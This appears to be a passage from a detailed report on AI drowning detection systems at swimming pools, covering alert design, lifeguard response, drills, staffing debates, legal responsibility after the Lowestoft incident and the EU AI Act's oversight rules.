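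Responding to a false alert does little harm at a pool, so lifeguards can also act on weaker evidence. Alaimo's "fraction of a doubt" is a questionable standard for sending armed officers to a school but a good one for sending a lifeguard into the water, as long as someone else watches the other swimmers.

Handover is a smaller problem at a pool, since the person who verifies an alert would usually also carry out any rescue. A lifeguard who decides that a swimmer is fine doesn't need to convince a principal, a police precinct and patrol officers. But handovers can still happen at pools with several lifeguards. In Cologne, where each shift has three smartwatches, one lifeguard might dismiss an alert that a colleague had good reason to take seriously, or all three might assume that someone else was checking. Nobody has published evidence of how often either happens.

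The most dangerous mistake is also different at a pool. At Kenwood, harm came from someone reviving an alert that reviewers had rightly cancelled, so Omnilert's conclusion that "a canceled alert must stay canceled" makes sense when an alert can bring armed police. The same rule could be fatal at a pool. In the Sydney case, if the lifeguard's first dismissal had silenced the system for that part of the pool, no second alert would have brought the lifeguard back to the person under the boom.

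## How should alerts and the response to them be designed?

The rule that tells a lifeguard whether to answer an alert can also guide what they do next. In its simplest form, it is to act when the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that a swimmer needs help, H is the harm that acting would prevent, and C is the downside of acting, mainly the time the lifeguard spends not watching other swimmers. Looking at the water takes seconds and going in takes minutes, so a lifeguard needs much stronger evidence to go in than to look.

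### Look, approach, go in

The example pool has five needless alerts a day and one swimmer who needs help every 30 open days. About one alert in 190 is real. If the pool is open ten hours a day, the chance that another swimmer gets into trouble during a ten-second check is about 1 in 108,000. The check is therefore more than 500 times as likely to find someone who needs help as to coincide with the start of another emergency. Checking would still be well worth the risk even if lifeguards had already noticed nine out of ten of the real emergencies.

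By this measure, even jumping in at every alert would be better than ignoring them all, but looking first takes only about three seconds and usually shows whether someone needs help. Lifeguards who never looked first would reach a swimmer in trouble three seconds sooner, but they would spend over six hours in the water on needless rescues for each real emergency.

The same reasoning leads to a graded response. The table assumes that the lifeguard can dismiss 95% of harmless alerts by looking and 90% of the rest by walking closer, and never dismisses a real emergency.

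| Step | Rough cost | Chance that the emergency is real | Go on to the next step if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the place | 3 seconds | 1 in 190 | The swimmer is not clearly fine |
| Approach and call out | 15 seconds | 1 in 10 | The swimmer does not respond, or the lifeguard still can't see them |
| Enter the water | 2 minutes | 1 in 2 | – |

A lifeguard who sees someone motionless underwater should skip the second step. The swimmer probably can't hear a shout, and the system may already have waited 10 or 15 seconds before giving the alert.

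Lifeguards may dismiss a real emergency, since those tested by Laxton and colleagues failed to recognise one in six drowning swimmers. A lifeguard who decides a swimmer is fine should therefore look again a few seconds later, and the system should repeat the alert if the swimmer still hasn't moved, as happened in the Sydney case.

Some watches also show a picture, and looking at it first can waste time. Suppose that reading the picture takes a seconds, that it settles the matter for a share q of alerts, and that checking the water takes b seconds. Starting with the picture takes a + (1 − q) × b seconds on average, so it is quicker only if:

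a < q × b

If looking at the picture takes four seconds and is enough to resolve half of all alerts, looking at it first saves time on average only when checking the water takes more than eight seconds. A lifeguard who can see the place by turning their head should do that first. One who has to walk to the far end should set off at once and glance at the picture on the way, because looking at it before leaving might save time on average but would delay them by four seconds in a real emergency.

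### Watch, screen or siren

An alert has to interrupt the lifeguard and then show them where to look. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, a paper about people who monitor equipment, explains why many alarms combine sound with light. People hear a sound from any direction, even while concentrating on something else, and then search for the flashing light that marks the place.

Makers of detection systems have combined these elements in different ways. The examples come from ukactive's 2019 product review, and current versions may differ.

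| Form of alert | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartwatch | AngelEye | Reaches a lifeguard who is moving around | Only the wearer notices it |
| Portable radio and a screen | SwimEye | Gives the location without a trip to the screen | Other radio traffic may compete with it |
| Screen with poolside alarms | Poseidon | Everyone nearby notices | Every false alert is public |
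| Marker in the water | BlueFox wristband, which releases a flashing balloon with a 100-decibel alarm | Shows rescuers where to go | Works only for swimmers who wear it |

When most alerts are false, a quiet vibration is probably a better first alert for a lifeguard than a siren. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found some evidence that sounds drew student pilots away from their other task as false alerts became more common, and a lifeguard's other task is watching everyone else in the pool.

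A siren has one advantage over a watch because bathers can hear it and help. At Inglewood, another swimmer reached the man before the lifeguard did. The siren must sound different from the fire alarm, or bathers may head for the exits.

Changing the form of an alert may not be enough if people have learned to doubt it. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes a task similar to lifeguarding, in which people looked for hazards in moving road scenes. In an experiment where the system both gave false alarms and missed hazards, people ignored the warning sounds whether the system was more or less reliable. Some other driving studies found that people complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, while others found no difference.

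The Conversation points out that too much detail in an alert overwhelms people and too little leads them to ignore it. The article doesn't test any particular design, but a lifeguard's needs suggest starting with a vibration, then showing the location in large type, then the picture. The location matters most because lifeguards are good at recognising a drowning person once they look at one. It should stay visible when the lifeguard enlarges the picture, since zooming in may have hidden the cancellation message at Kenwood.

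A smartwatch can also distract lifeguards. The American Red Cross lists electronic devices among the things that take their attention from the water, so a lifeguard's watch should show only pool alerts.

### Unanswered alerts and a second lifeguard

An alert that goes to only one lifeguard fails if that lifeguard is in the water, is away from the poolside or doesn't feel the vibration. The system can send any unacknowledged alert to a second lifeguard. Suppose it sends the first alert 15 seconds after a swimmer stops moving and alerts the second lifeguard 10 seconds later. If the second lifeguard takes 5 seconds to look and 20 to reach the swimmer, help arrives after 50 seconds. If the system waits 30 seconds between alerts instead of 10, help arrives after 70 seconds.

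Acknowledging an alert should mean "I am checking", not "the swimmer is fine". If one tap closes the alert, a lifeguard who taps out of habit also stops anyone else from hearing about it. A safer design would have the lifeguard tap again to record the outcome, and would alert everyone if they don't and the swimmer still hasn't moved.

Escalation can also make sirens less of a nuisance without delaying the first alert. In the earlier invented example, 20 swimmers a day lay still for more than 10 seconds, but only one for more than 30. If a watch vibrated after 10 seconds and a siren sounded after 30, staff would get 20 quiet nuisance alerts a day and only one loud one. The WAVE headset already works in this order. But staff must be able to stop the escalation, even if the screen freezes.

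Sending the first alert to two people at once avoids a wait before the second person is alerted, but it can weaken each person's sense of responsibility. If each lifeguard fails to respond to 10% of alerts, and their failures are unrelated, both fail only 1% of the time. If each relies on the other and fails 32% of the time, both fail about 10% of the time, no better than one lifeguard alone.

Pools can avoid this by deciding in advance who checks an alert. The lifeguard responsible for that part of the pool should go, while the second lifeguard watches the swimmers the first has left. This also lowers the cost of acting, C, so the first lifeguard can go in on weaker evidence. One lifeguard in ukactive's survey liked that colleagues who received the alert could help or calm other swimmers.

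### Should an alert show how likely it is to be real?

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed alarms that show how likely they are to be real. Such a system has at least two thresholds, so weak evidence triggers a warning and strong evidence triggers an alarm. A lifeguard's watch might vibrate gently for a swimmer who is probably holding their breath and strongly for one who sank without moving.

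Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded alerts with ordinary alarms. Sixty people in a simulated chemical plant decided whether to repair containers while doing arithmetic as a second task. Half of them could check a container before deciding. Both systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, but the graded system split them into 52 warnings and 16 alarms.

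| Signal | Share that were real | Acted on, no check possible | Checked first, when possible | Acted on without checking, when a check was possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 43% | About 70% | 92% | 1% |
| Warning | 29% | 31% | 92% | 1% |
| Graded alarm | 88% | 99% | 37% | 63% |

The graded system led to fewer wrong decisions only when people couldn't check. When they could, they did better at the arithmetic because they skipped many of the checks on alarms. A lifeguard gains little from this, because skipping the check would mean going into the water without looking.

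Grading alerts can also encourage people to ignore real emergencies that produce only a warning. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, gave 44 students either ordinary alarms for faulty containers or a system with one or two grades of warning below the alarm. The students could not check whether a container was faulty. With one grade of warning, they acted on all 16 alarms but only 12 of the 52 warnings. At the stated reliability, roughly 12 of the 40 warnings they ignored would have been real. The graded systems reduced needless repairs but did not significantly reduce the number of faulty containers they missed.

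An ordinary alarm with a high threshold may work better than graded alarms. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, compared graded alarms with two ordinary systems, one with a low threshold and one with a high one. The high-threshold system itself missed more events, but people working with it missed the fewest overall. A plausible reason is that they answered more of its alarms.

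Whether a higher alert threshold would help at a pool depends on how much lifeguards' responses improve when they get fewer alerts. Suppose a low threshold detects 90% of emergencies but lifeguards properly check only 70% of alerts, while a high threshold detects 80% and lifeguards properly check 95%. Lifeguards would then properly check 63% of emergencies with the low threshold and 76% with the high one. But if they properly check 95% of alerts either way, the low threshold is better, at about 86%. A pool should therefore measure how well staff respond to alerts before it asks for fewer of them.

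Other studies of graded alarms have had mixed results. Bustamante and Bliss's *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (2005) found that people with graded alarms responded more to true signals than to false ones, especially when they were busy. This is promising for pools, where alerts tend to come in crowded sessions. But the student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* did no better with three levels of alert than with two, and Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey's *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* found no benefit from grading when checking an alarm became harder.

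Real emergencies are also much rarer at pools than in these experiments. If the strongest grade contained 70% of the real alerts at the example pool but only 10% of the needless ones, about one strong alert in 28 would be real, compared with one weak alert in 570. The grades would be useful, but nearly all strong alerts would still be false, and three in ten real emergencies would produce only a weak alert. Grades could reasonably determine how loud an alert is or how many people receive it, but lifeguards should look at the water whatever the grade.

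### Telling staff how often the system is wrong

In a laboratory study, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) found that people gained faith in a system when they learned how many of its alerts were false. Managers may worry that lifeguards would lose faith. The researchers asked 70 students to look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. In some parts of the experiment, software drew a box around anything it classified as a mine.

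The researchers used the software at two settings, both right about 83% of the time. One setting gave false alarms for 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines, while the other gave false alarms for 24% and missed 10%. The researchers told half of the students which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect.

The informed students trusted the software more. They were about equally ready to report a mine at both settings, while the uninformed students reported mines more readily when the software gave more false alarms. The information did not make anyone measurably better at telling mines from other objects. With practice, students working alone were right 84% of the time, compared with 81% and 82% with the software.

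Being honest about false alarms therefore needn't damage trust, but this experiment can't show how lifeguards would react if a much larger share of alerts were false. A lifeguard who hears only that one alert in 500 leads to a rescue might conclude that alerts aren't worth answering. Managers should also explain that a check takes seconds and that the alert may be for a swimmer in trouble whom nobody has noticed.

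They also need to choose their figures carefully. Students in the experiment were told to expect false alarms in 12% or 24% of trials, but these were percentages of the images without mines, which made up only half of the trials. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future research test the effect of telling people the predictive value instead.

Lifeguards also need to know about the system's misses, which they can't learn about from experience. A plan of the pool that marks where the system failed to detect the dummy would be more useful than an overall detection rate, because it would show them where to watch most closely.

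Lifeguards must also know when the system isn't working, because a lack of alerts is then no sign that swimmers are safe. According to ukactive, ISO 20380 requires a system to show in at least two ways that its hardware is running, and to notify staff immediately if detection gets worse, and by how much. A lifeguard at the poolside won't see a warning on an office screen, so their watch should show it too.

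### Fitting screens into the 10:20 rule

The ten-second scan in the 10:20 rule leaves no time to check a screen. Pools with underwater cameras have tried to add a screen check, but in 2019 ukactive found no guidance on how to do this. Of the lifeguards who had used a detection system, 85% had never received an adapted version of the rule.

Pools most often adapted the ten-second scan by giving five seconds to the pool and five to the screen. The maker of Poolview Plus recommended a similar split, with four or five seconds for the screen. Other pools added a look at the screen after the ten-second scan.

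Neither approach works well with many cameras. Lifeguards in the focus groups said that nobody can look at eight screens in ten seconds, or 1.25 seconds each. A 5:5 split would allow about 0.6 seconds per screen and take the lifeguard's eyes off the water half the time. Five seconds is also hardly realistic for scanning the pool, since Smith and colleagues found that lifeguards couldn't keep scanning the whole pool every ten seconds even without a screen. Adding five seconds for the screen after each full scan takes less time from the water, but still leaves nobody watching the water for a third of the time.

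The WIRH's *How can training improve lifeguard incident detection?* (2021) attributes the rule to a 2002 study by Jeff Ellis & Associates. It also reports that researchers disagree about whether lifeguards should scan in a set pattern. Some think a pattern prevents lifeguards from skipping areas, while others have found that it can make people overlook things. The American Red Cross says the evidence does not support fixed patterns because following one takes attention away from the swimmers.

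If the software gives alerts, lifeguards shouldn't have to scan the screens as well. They can watch the water and use a screen to check an alert or see beneath glare. If the cameras give no alerts, someone else should watch the screens. Most users in ukactive's survey found the screens easy to monitor, but they could still have missed something in the water while looking at them.

### Training and staged drownings

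Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, as summarised by ukactive, requires pools to train staff to use a detection system and ensure they respond promptly to every alarm. Pools should also include the system in their written procedures for normal operation and emergencies. Those procedures are the natural place to state who checks an alert, who watches the other swimmers and when to enter the water.

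Royal Life Saving's free online course in Australia lasts 70 minutes. Splash's *Free online AI training helps lifeguards keep swimmers safer* describes videos, interviews and interactive pool scenarios, with a digital badge at the end. Paul Barry, head of Royal Life Saving Queensland, says the course gives staff the confidence to use the technology properly. It is a sensible introduction, but staff can gain confidence without gaining skill, and there are no published results on whether people respond better afterwards.

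The American Red Cross guidelines, last updated in 2023, don't cover alerts from detection systems, but they recommend video practice for new lifeguards and suggest virtual reality as another way to teach scanning. Either could include alerts, most of them needless, so that trainees practise looking properly at every one.

Lifeguards can't get enough practice from real emergencies. According to Splash, about four people a year drown in Australia's public and commercial pools, although lifeguards there carry out more than 8,000 rescues. Staged drownings can provide the extra practice.

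Many pools already hold simulated drownings, often because their insurers require them. The WIRH describes a typical one, in which a supervisor arrives unannounced, tells the lifeguards that a test is about to happen and puts a dummy in the water. The supervisor then watches the rescue and comments on it. Lifeguards get good practice at rescuing someone this way, but little at deciding whether an alert is real, because they know a dummy is coming.

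A better exercise for that purpose would be to place the dummy without warning during a normal session, with an extra lifeguard covering the pool. When the system gave an alert, the lifeguard would have to find the dummy and go in. Supervisors could vary the exercise by hiding the dummy in glare or having a volunteer lie still and then surface. They could also use two dummies at once, because ISO requires systems to detect simultaneous incidents but doesn't include this in the regular test.

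Staged drownings also raise the share of alerts that need a rescue. With five needless alerts a day, about one alert in 36 would need a rescue if drills were weekly, and one in six if they were daily. Volunteers in Getty's experiment responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, which would take more than three drills a day. Few pools could manage that, but even with weekly drills, a lifeguard who answers a fifth of the alerts would respond to about ten staged drownings a year. Staff may start to assume that every alert is a drill, so they should always complete the rescue before anyone tells them it was staged.

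Feedback seems to matter as much as practice. Lifeguards in the 2025 study by Sharpe and colleagues improved after a trainer replayed the drownings they had missed. The WIRH also describes a 2007 study by Schwebel, Lindsay and Simpson of 14 lifeguards at a public pool. After an hour-long meeting about the risk and severity of drowning and the obstacles to good scanning, their surveillance improved for the remaining two weeks of the study. The researchers didn't expect the improvement to last, and the study had no comparison group.

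Managers should avoid making drills feel threatening. The WIRH cites research suggesting that a little unease keeps people alert, while too much makes them anxious.

### Tests that find blind spots

Staff need to test the equipment as well as themselves. ISO requires a full test every six months. This took ukactive's researchers between 90 minutes and two hours and needed at least three people, which may explain why some pools seem to neglect it.

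The daily test covers too little of the pool to replace it. A 25-metre pool can have 54 test positions, so if a camera fault leaves one of them blind, testing one position at random each day will take 54 days on average to find it. After six months, or about 175 open days, staff would probably still have missed two positions. Testing the positions in order would cover the whole pool in 54 days, or in nine days at six positions a day.

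Tests in an empty pool also miss the problems that swimmers cause. ukactive recommends testing part of the pool during quiet public sessions. In its own trial, which was fairly easy to run, an assistant swam among the bathers and moved the dummy around without disturbing the usual lanes. If a lifeguard also responds to the alert, one exercise can test the camera, the watch and the lifeguard's response.

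### What to record after each alert

ukactive points out that nobody checks whether pools keep the 30-day alarm log that ISO requires. A count of alerts shows how often the system interrupts staff, but not how well they respond. A more useful log would record:

- when and where the alert came, and what set it off
- when a lifeguard acknowledged it and when they finished checking
- whether the swimmer needed nothing, a word of advice or a rescue
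- every rescue that began without an alert
- the results of drills and tests, separate from real incidents

A pool should review its slowest responses as well as its typical response time, because averages can hide the most dangerous delays. On the children's ward in Philadelphia, some alarms went unanswered for over an hour, which the typical response time did not show. The pool should also compare busy sessions with quiet ones. Staff need to fill in the log promptly, particularly in Cologne, where the system deletes video after 60 seconds.

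A pool can also use the log to identify alerts it could prevent. In hospitals, a few causes can account for many of the alarms. *Reducing False Alarms of Intensive Care Online-Monitoring Systems* describes 9,290 alarms in about 1,246 hours of monitoring, or seven to eight an hour. Simple thresholds, such as a limit on heart rate, triggered just over half of them. Alarms were more frequent in the morning and afternoon, probably because nurses set some off while caring for patients. In the San Francisco study, fixing the problem with one patient's monitor would have prevented nearly half of the alarms that nurses assessed.

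A pool might find that 60 of its 150 alerts in a month came from one lane line on sunny afternoons. A blind or a better camera angle could remove those alerts, 40% of the total, without raising the threshold for the rest of the pool. Staff should then retest the area to make sure the system still detects a body there.

Managers misuse response times if they punish slow answers, because lifeguards can then improve their figures by tapping the watch to acknowledge an alert before they look at the water. Drills with a dummy on the pool bottom guard against this, since a lifeguard who only taps the watch will not recover the dummy.

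## Can alerts justify fewer lifeguards, and who answers for a missed one?

British guidance and the international standard let a pool use a detection system to justify fewer lifeguards only if a risk assessment shows that swimmers will be just as safe. No operator appears to have published such an assessment. The operator has the widest legal duties, but if the system fails to signal a drowning, the lifeguard is often the first to face questions.

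### What the rules allow

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recommends no specific number of lifeguards because pools and their uses vary too much, according to its *Swimming pool safety management*. Each operator has to decide through a risk assessment. The main guidance is HSE's *Health and safety in swimming pools* (2018), known as HSG179, whose fourth edition is still current, with minor amendments up to February 2024. According to ukactive's summary of HSG179, operators can reduce staffing and observation if they can show the same level of safety that a lifeguard's observation would provide.

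ISO 20380 seems to give two answers on whether drowning detection systems can justify fewer lifeguards. Its introduction rules out using them as a reason to reduce human monitoring, unless a robust risk assessment shows that this is possible without compromising safety. But clause 4.1 describes them as designed to complement lifeguards and "not designed to reduce lifeguard supervision or staffing levels". The two passages are compatible if the introduction is about what an operator may do and clause 4.1 is about what the equipment is for. On that reading, an operator who cuts staff because of the cameras is using them for something their makers did not design them to do, and has to prove that it is safe.

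The draft of ISO 20288, the standard for earlier signs of distress, keeps the exception for risk assessments but leaves out the sentence about staffing levels. The 2019 German guideline is stricter and permits the systems only as support for poolside supervision.

ukactive's *Swimming Pool Supervision Technology* (2025), the third edition of the British leisure industry's own guidance, rules out using the systems to eliminate the lifeguard's role, but it could still lead to smaller teams. Under HSG179, lifeguards should be able to see the whole pool, from the surface to the floor. Operators use a Lifeguard Zone Visibility Test to find places where a lifeguard could not see a casualty and to help set the number of lifeguards. The 2025 guidance allows the lifeguard and the system to achieve full visibility together. If glare hides one corner, a pool could therefore add a camera instead of a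 second lifeguard. It would cut no existing jobs, but it would have fewer lifeguards than it would have needed without the camera.

In *Drowning detection system at Jubilee2*, Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council answers "Not necessarily" to the question of whether the system would mean fewer lifeguards. The council explains that visibility tests, activities and swimmer numbers still determine how many are on duty.

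The phrase "equally safe" also doesn't specify what the operator should compare the pool with. If the baseline is the same pool before it had cameras, the operator can use the safety gained from the system to justify employing fewer lifeguards. If the baseline is a pool with cameras and a full team, almost no staffing cut would be acceptable. HSG179, as ukactive summarises it, points to the first baseline. That is defensible, but swimmers who hear that a new system makes their pool safer may assume that the operator used the second.

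### The operators' case

BlueFit, an Australian pool management company, has made the clearest public statement about cutting staff. In Australasian Leisure Management's *Lynxight Drowning Prevention Technology enters the Australian market* (2023), its chief executive, Todd McHardy, said that the Lynxight system would never replace lifeguards but that staffing "will reduce by up to 20% in some locations". No independent report shows whether BlueFit made the cuts or, if it did, whether safety changed.

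BlueFit's operations manager, Tommy Hughes, said the previous summer had brought the most near misses and rescues in the company's 16 years, and that its lifeguards were younger, harder to keep on task and more tired from covering for absent colleagues. He said the system had limitations but let BlueFit consider different lifeguard levels and vary its supervision plans. These problems are a better reason to add cameras than to cut staff, because tired lifeguards who are already covering shortages would have more to do.

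In *What Does "Up to 20% Staffing Reduction" Really Mean at a Pool?*, the vendor Lynxight more modestly describes the 20% as a saving in scheduled hours, which a pool makes by matching its rota to the number of swimmers. Its example is a quiet session with four lifeguards and ten swimmers. Lynxight does not support having fewer lifeguards at a busy session, and it warns that legal minimums still apply.

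If Lynxight is right, drowning alerts have little to do with the reduction in lifeguard hours. A pool could cut the same hours using head counts from a turnstile, and the argument would hold even if the system never detected a drowning. It isn't clear from McHardy's words which argument BlueFit had in mind, but McHardy spoke of staffing straight after describing how much better the system was than lifeguards at finding a submerged person, which suggests that detection played a part.

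The WIRH reports that operators buy these systems partly to cut staffing costs and spend the savings on longer opening hours and larger pools. Irregularly shaped leisure pools are especially expensive to staff because lifeguards can't see all of the water from a few positions. If a pool has to close because it can't cut staff, fewer people learn to swim, and some may go to a river or beach with no lifeguard. An operator who relies on this argument should show that the pool would otherwise close.

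### The reply from lifesaving bodies

Royal Life Saving Australia opposes any use of detection systems to replace lifeguards' supervision. Its guideline calls these systems reactive because they respond once something has gone wrong, while lifeguards can act beforehand. RJ Houston, speaking for the organisation in Edwards's report, also said the systems would not reduce staffing numbers.

The WIRH divides supervision into observing swimmers, intervening early to prevent harm, and being close enough to act at once. A detection system can take over part of the observing, but it can't tell a child to stop running, move a weak swimmer out of deep water or start resuscitation. According to Royal Life Saving Australia's *Lifeguards Save Lives*, a delay of even two or three minutes in giving rescue breaths, oxygen and defibrillation significantly reduces survival. Other bathers are a poor substitute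 for lifeguards, since 119 people drowned in Australia over 20 years while trying to rescue someone else.

The British lifesaving society, RLSS UK, leaves more room for cuts. In *Guard of honour*, its commercial director, Talbot, describes technology as a supplement to lifeguards unless a rigorous risk assessment shows that risk would be controlled equally well. RLSS UK helped Lynxight adapt its product for British pools, and Lynxight also partners with Royal Life Saving Australia. Both organisations train lifeguards too, so they have an interest in sales of detection systems and in the jobs those systems might threaten.

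Some pools operate without lifeguards. For these, ukactive's *Non-Lifeguarded Swimming Pool Guidance ING02* (2026) lists automated detection alongside alarms, periodic checks and trained emergency responders. A system is likely to help most there, because otherwise nobody may be watching, but an alert achieves little if the person who receives it is at a reception desk and can't swim well enough to recover someone from the water. Northern Ireland's regulator, HSENI, still advises in *Swimming pool supervision* (2022) that constant watching from the poolside gives the best assurance of safety. In a Scottish inquiry into a man's drowning in 2011, published by the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service (2015), the sheriff found that constant poolside supervision was a reasonable precaution that might have prevented the death.

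### What changes when one lifeguard leaves

Cutting the number of lifeguards by 20%, from five to four, gives each remaining lifeguard 25% more swimmers to watch. With 300 people in the water, the number per lifeguard rises from 60 to 75. Royal Life Saving Australia cites a 2023 study by Araiza-Alba and colleagues that found detection was delayed above 75 swimmers per lifeguard, so this pool would be right at that threshold.

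The extra alerts for each remaining lifeguard matter less. Five needless alerts a day come to one for each of five lifeguards, or 1.25 for each of four. But losing a lifeguard has a greater effect on a small team. When one of two lifeguards checks an alert, the other can watch everyone else. A lifeguard working alone has to leave the other swimmers unwatched, for a few seconds during a check and for minutes during a rescue. A lone lifeguard also has no colleague to take over an unanswered alert or to look again at a swimmer wrongly judged to be fine.

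With fewer lifeguards, each may have to walk further to reach a swimmer. If two lifeguards stand beside a 50-metre pool, each in the middle of their own half, neither has to walk more than 12.5 metres along the side to draw level with a swimmer. A single lifeguard in the middle may have to walk 25 metres. At two metres a second, the longest walk rises from about 6 seconds to 12.5.

RLSS UK's current rule, Natural Scan: 20, has lifeguards scan continuously and requires operators to ensure that lifeguards can reach any part of their zone within 20 seconds. The lone lifeguard would have 7.5 seconds left to reach the swimmer from the side, down from nearly 14. In a narrow pool that may be enough, so an operator could comply with the rule even though the slowest rescues would take about six seconds longer.

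A smaller team also depends more on the equipment. If the cameras fail during a session, the pool must bring in more lifeguards or get people out of the water. One pool in ukactive's survey needed extra lifeguards on every shift when its system broke down, probably because it had come to rely on the cameras when setting its staffing levels.

Detection systems may also tempt operators to give lifeguards other work. McHardy said that the system significantly reduced risk at some swimming schools, where the coordinator is a qualified lifeguard but also has to deal with parents and assessments. WorkSafe Queensland's *Supervision at public swimming pools* is much stricter about such arrangements. Where a risk assessment calls for a supervisor, an operator fails in its duty if other tasks distract that person, and should employ someone else for those tasks or keep swimmers out in the meantime.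 Queensland's rules don't apply to BlueFit's first sites, which were in Melbourne and Sydney, but the principle is sound anywhere.

### What a risk assessment would need

An operator can't show that a smaller team is safe by pointing to a year without a death. At the example pool, one swimmer drowns unnoticed every five years on average, so the chance of a year with no such drowning is about 82%. If cutting staff doubled the risk, the chance would still be 67%. Even national figures include few cases. Royal Life Saving Australia counted six drowning deaths and 18 non-fatal drownings at the country's publicly accessible pools in 2023, compared with more than 7,800 rescues.

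An assessment would therefore have to rely mainly on staged emergencies. It should compare the full team without the system and the smaller team with it, at the same pool and in equally busy sessions. The evidence would include:

- how many staged emergencies each arrangement misses altogether
- how long it takes to reach the casualty and bring them to the side, including when one lifeguard is already busy
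- how quickly staff notice a camera or network failure, and how long it takes to restore full supervision
- how often lifeguards prevent trouble before any alert, for example by moving a weak swimmer to shallow water
- whether the results still hold some months later, when staff have become used to the system

Someone other than the supplier should run the tests. The fourth item is the easiest to leave out because a detection system does not record accidents that a lifeguard prevented. An operator who compared only detection and response times would overlook much of the departing lifeguard's work.

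### Who has which duty

British law divides responsibility between the operator and its staff. *Underwater surveillance technology*, a 2022 article by the law firm Kennedys, explains the two main provisions of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Section 3 requires operators to reduce risks to swimmers as far as is reasonably practicable. Section 7 requires every employee to take reasonable care of themselves and others. Suppliers also have duties under product safety law and the ISO standard. The table draws on both of ukactive's publications.

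| | Before the system goes live | While the pool is open |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Studies the pool, explains the system's limits, tests it and trains staff | Maintains the cameras and software |
| Operator | Assesses the risks, writes the procedures and checks that staff are competent | Controls crowding, glare and water clarity, and provides cover if the system fails |
| Lifeguard | Learns how to review an alert, cancel it and raise the pool alarm | Keeps watching, answers alerts and reports faults |

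The WIRH's *Automated Vehicles Act. A precedent for drowning detection systems* (2022), an opinion piece by D. Jacklin, compares these systems with self-driving cars. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had proposed that drivers remain responsible when a car only assists them, but that the company behind a self-driving car be responsible for how it drives. Jacklin likens today's detection systems to cars that only assist the driver, because Jacklin knew of no manufacturer that had claimed its product could work without human supervision. A supplier that made that claim would take on much more of the responsibility.

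Jacklin also expects investigators to look harder at pools where lifeguards can't see all of the water without the technology. That would include any pool that used a camera to pass its visibility test. An employee may be responsible if silencing an alarm makes a swimmer's injuries worse, and a designer may be responsible if the algorithm fails to detect a drowning. Jacklin predicts lawsuits over late detection, particularly if a system protects some groups of swimmers better than others.

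### The Lowestoft case

No published inquest, prosecution or civil judgment appears to have decided who is responsible when a pool's detection system is ignored, is disabled or fails to raise an alert. The WIRH's *What we can learn from water incidents in swimming pools?* summarises 50 cases, mostly British, and none of the summaries mentions such a failure. One, about a man who drowned at Mile End in London in 2016, includes the lesson that a detection system would have been a useful extra layer of protection. Most of the cases date from before these systems became common, so the absence of such failures from the summaries is not reassuring.

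An incident in Lowestoft, in the east of England, may lead to the first such ruling. On 1 May 2026, a member of the public saw a five-year-old boy lying unresponsive underwater at the Waterlane Leisure Centre, soon after a swimming lesson. A lifeguard pulled the boy out and resuscitated him. According to Head Topics' *Five Lifeguards Sacked Over AI System Blunder at Public Swimming Pool*, he had probably been underwater for about three minutes but recovered fully.

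The pool had eight underwater cameras and a system called Poolview Plus. GB News' *Lifeguards sacked for AI botch job after boy almost drowned* (2026) reports that someone had left a rescue buoy on the system's alert button, so no alarm reached the lifeguards. If that account is right, the equipment had not broken down, although some of the coverage calls this a malfunction. Neither report explains why the buoy was there. Staff may have been using it to hold down the button and stop repeated alarms, which would fit the complaints in ukactive's survey, or someone may have left it there carelessly.

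Five employees lost their jobs within the month, and all were seeking to appeal. Two had been on duty at the time. Another, a teenager, had worked earlier that day but left before the evening. A dismissal letter cited "misuse of the drowning detection system". The teenager denied ever misusing it, but admitted seeing it misused once, a few weeks into the job, and not reporting it. The operator, Everyone Active, has declined to give details while East Suffolk Council investigates.

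If the teenager's account is true, the practice had gone on for some time, and an investigator would want to know why managers had not noticed it. A daily test with a dummy should reveal a blocked alarm, but only if the button is still blocked during the test. The supplier may also bear some responsibility, since a safety system that can be silenced with a buoy should at least warn someone when that happens.

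### Does the EU AI Act apply?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

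Most pool systems probably fall outside these rules. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. It can also count if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, critical infrastructure, employment or the dispatch of emergency services. Drowning detection at a pool is not listed, though a coastal camera that helped to dispatch rescue crews would be a closer fit.

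A pool system might also qualify because of how managers use it. Annex III covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Lynxight records lifeguards' response times, and BlueFit planned to have a central team watch alerts live to check that local staff were responding properly. The Act doesn't cover BlueFit's Australian pools, but a German or Dutch operator could bring the software under the employment rules by using it to rate lifeguards. Those rules address the risk to lifeguards' jobs, although the risk to swimmers' lives is greater.

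Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even where the article applies, it fits pools imperfectly because it focuses on people accepting a system's output too readily, while the main danger at a pool is that lifeguards will rely too much on the absence of an alert.

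### When the human check is only nominal

Some researchers argue that keeping a person in charge can protect the technology and its owners more than the public. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the blame falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what happened.

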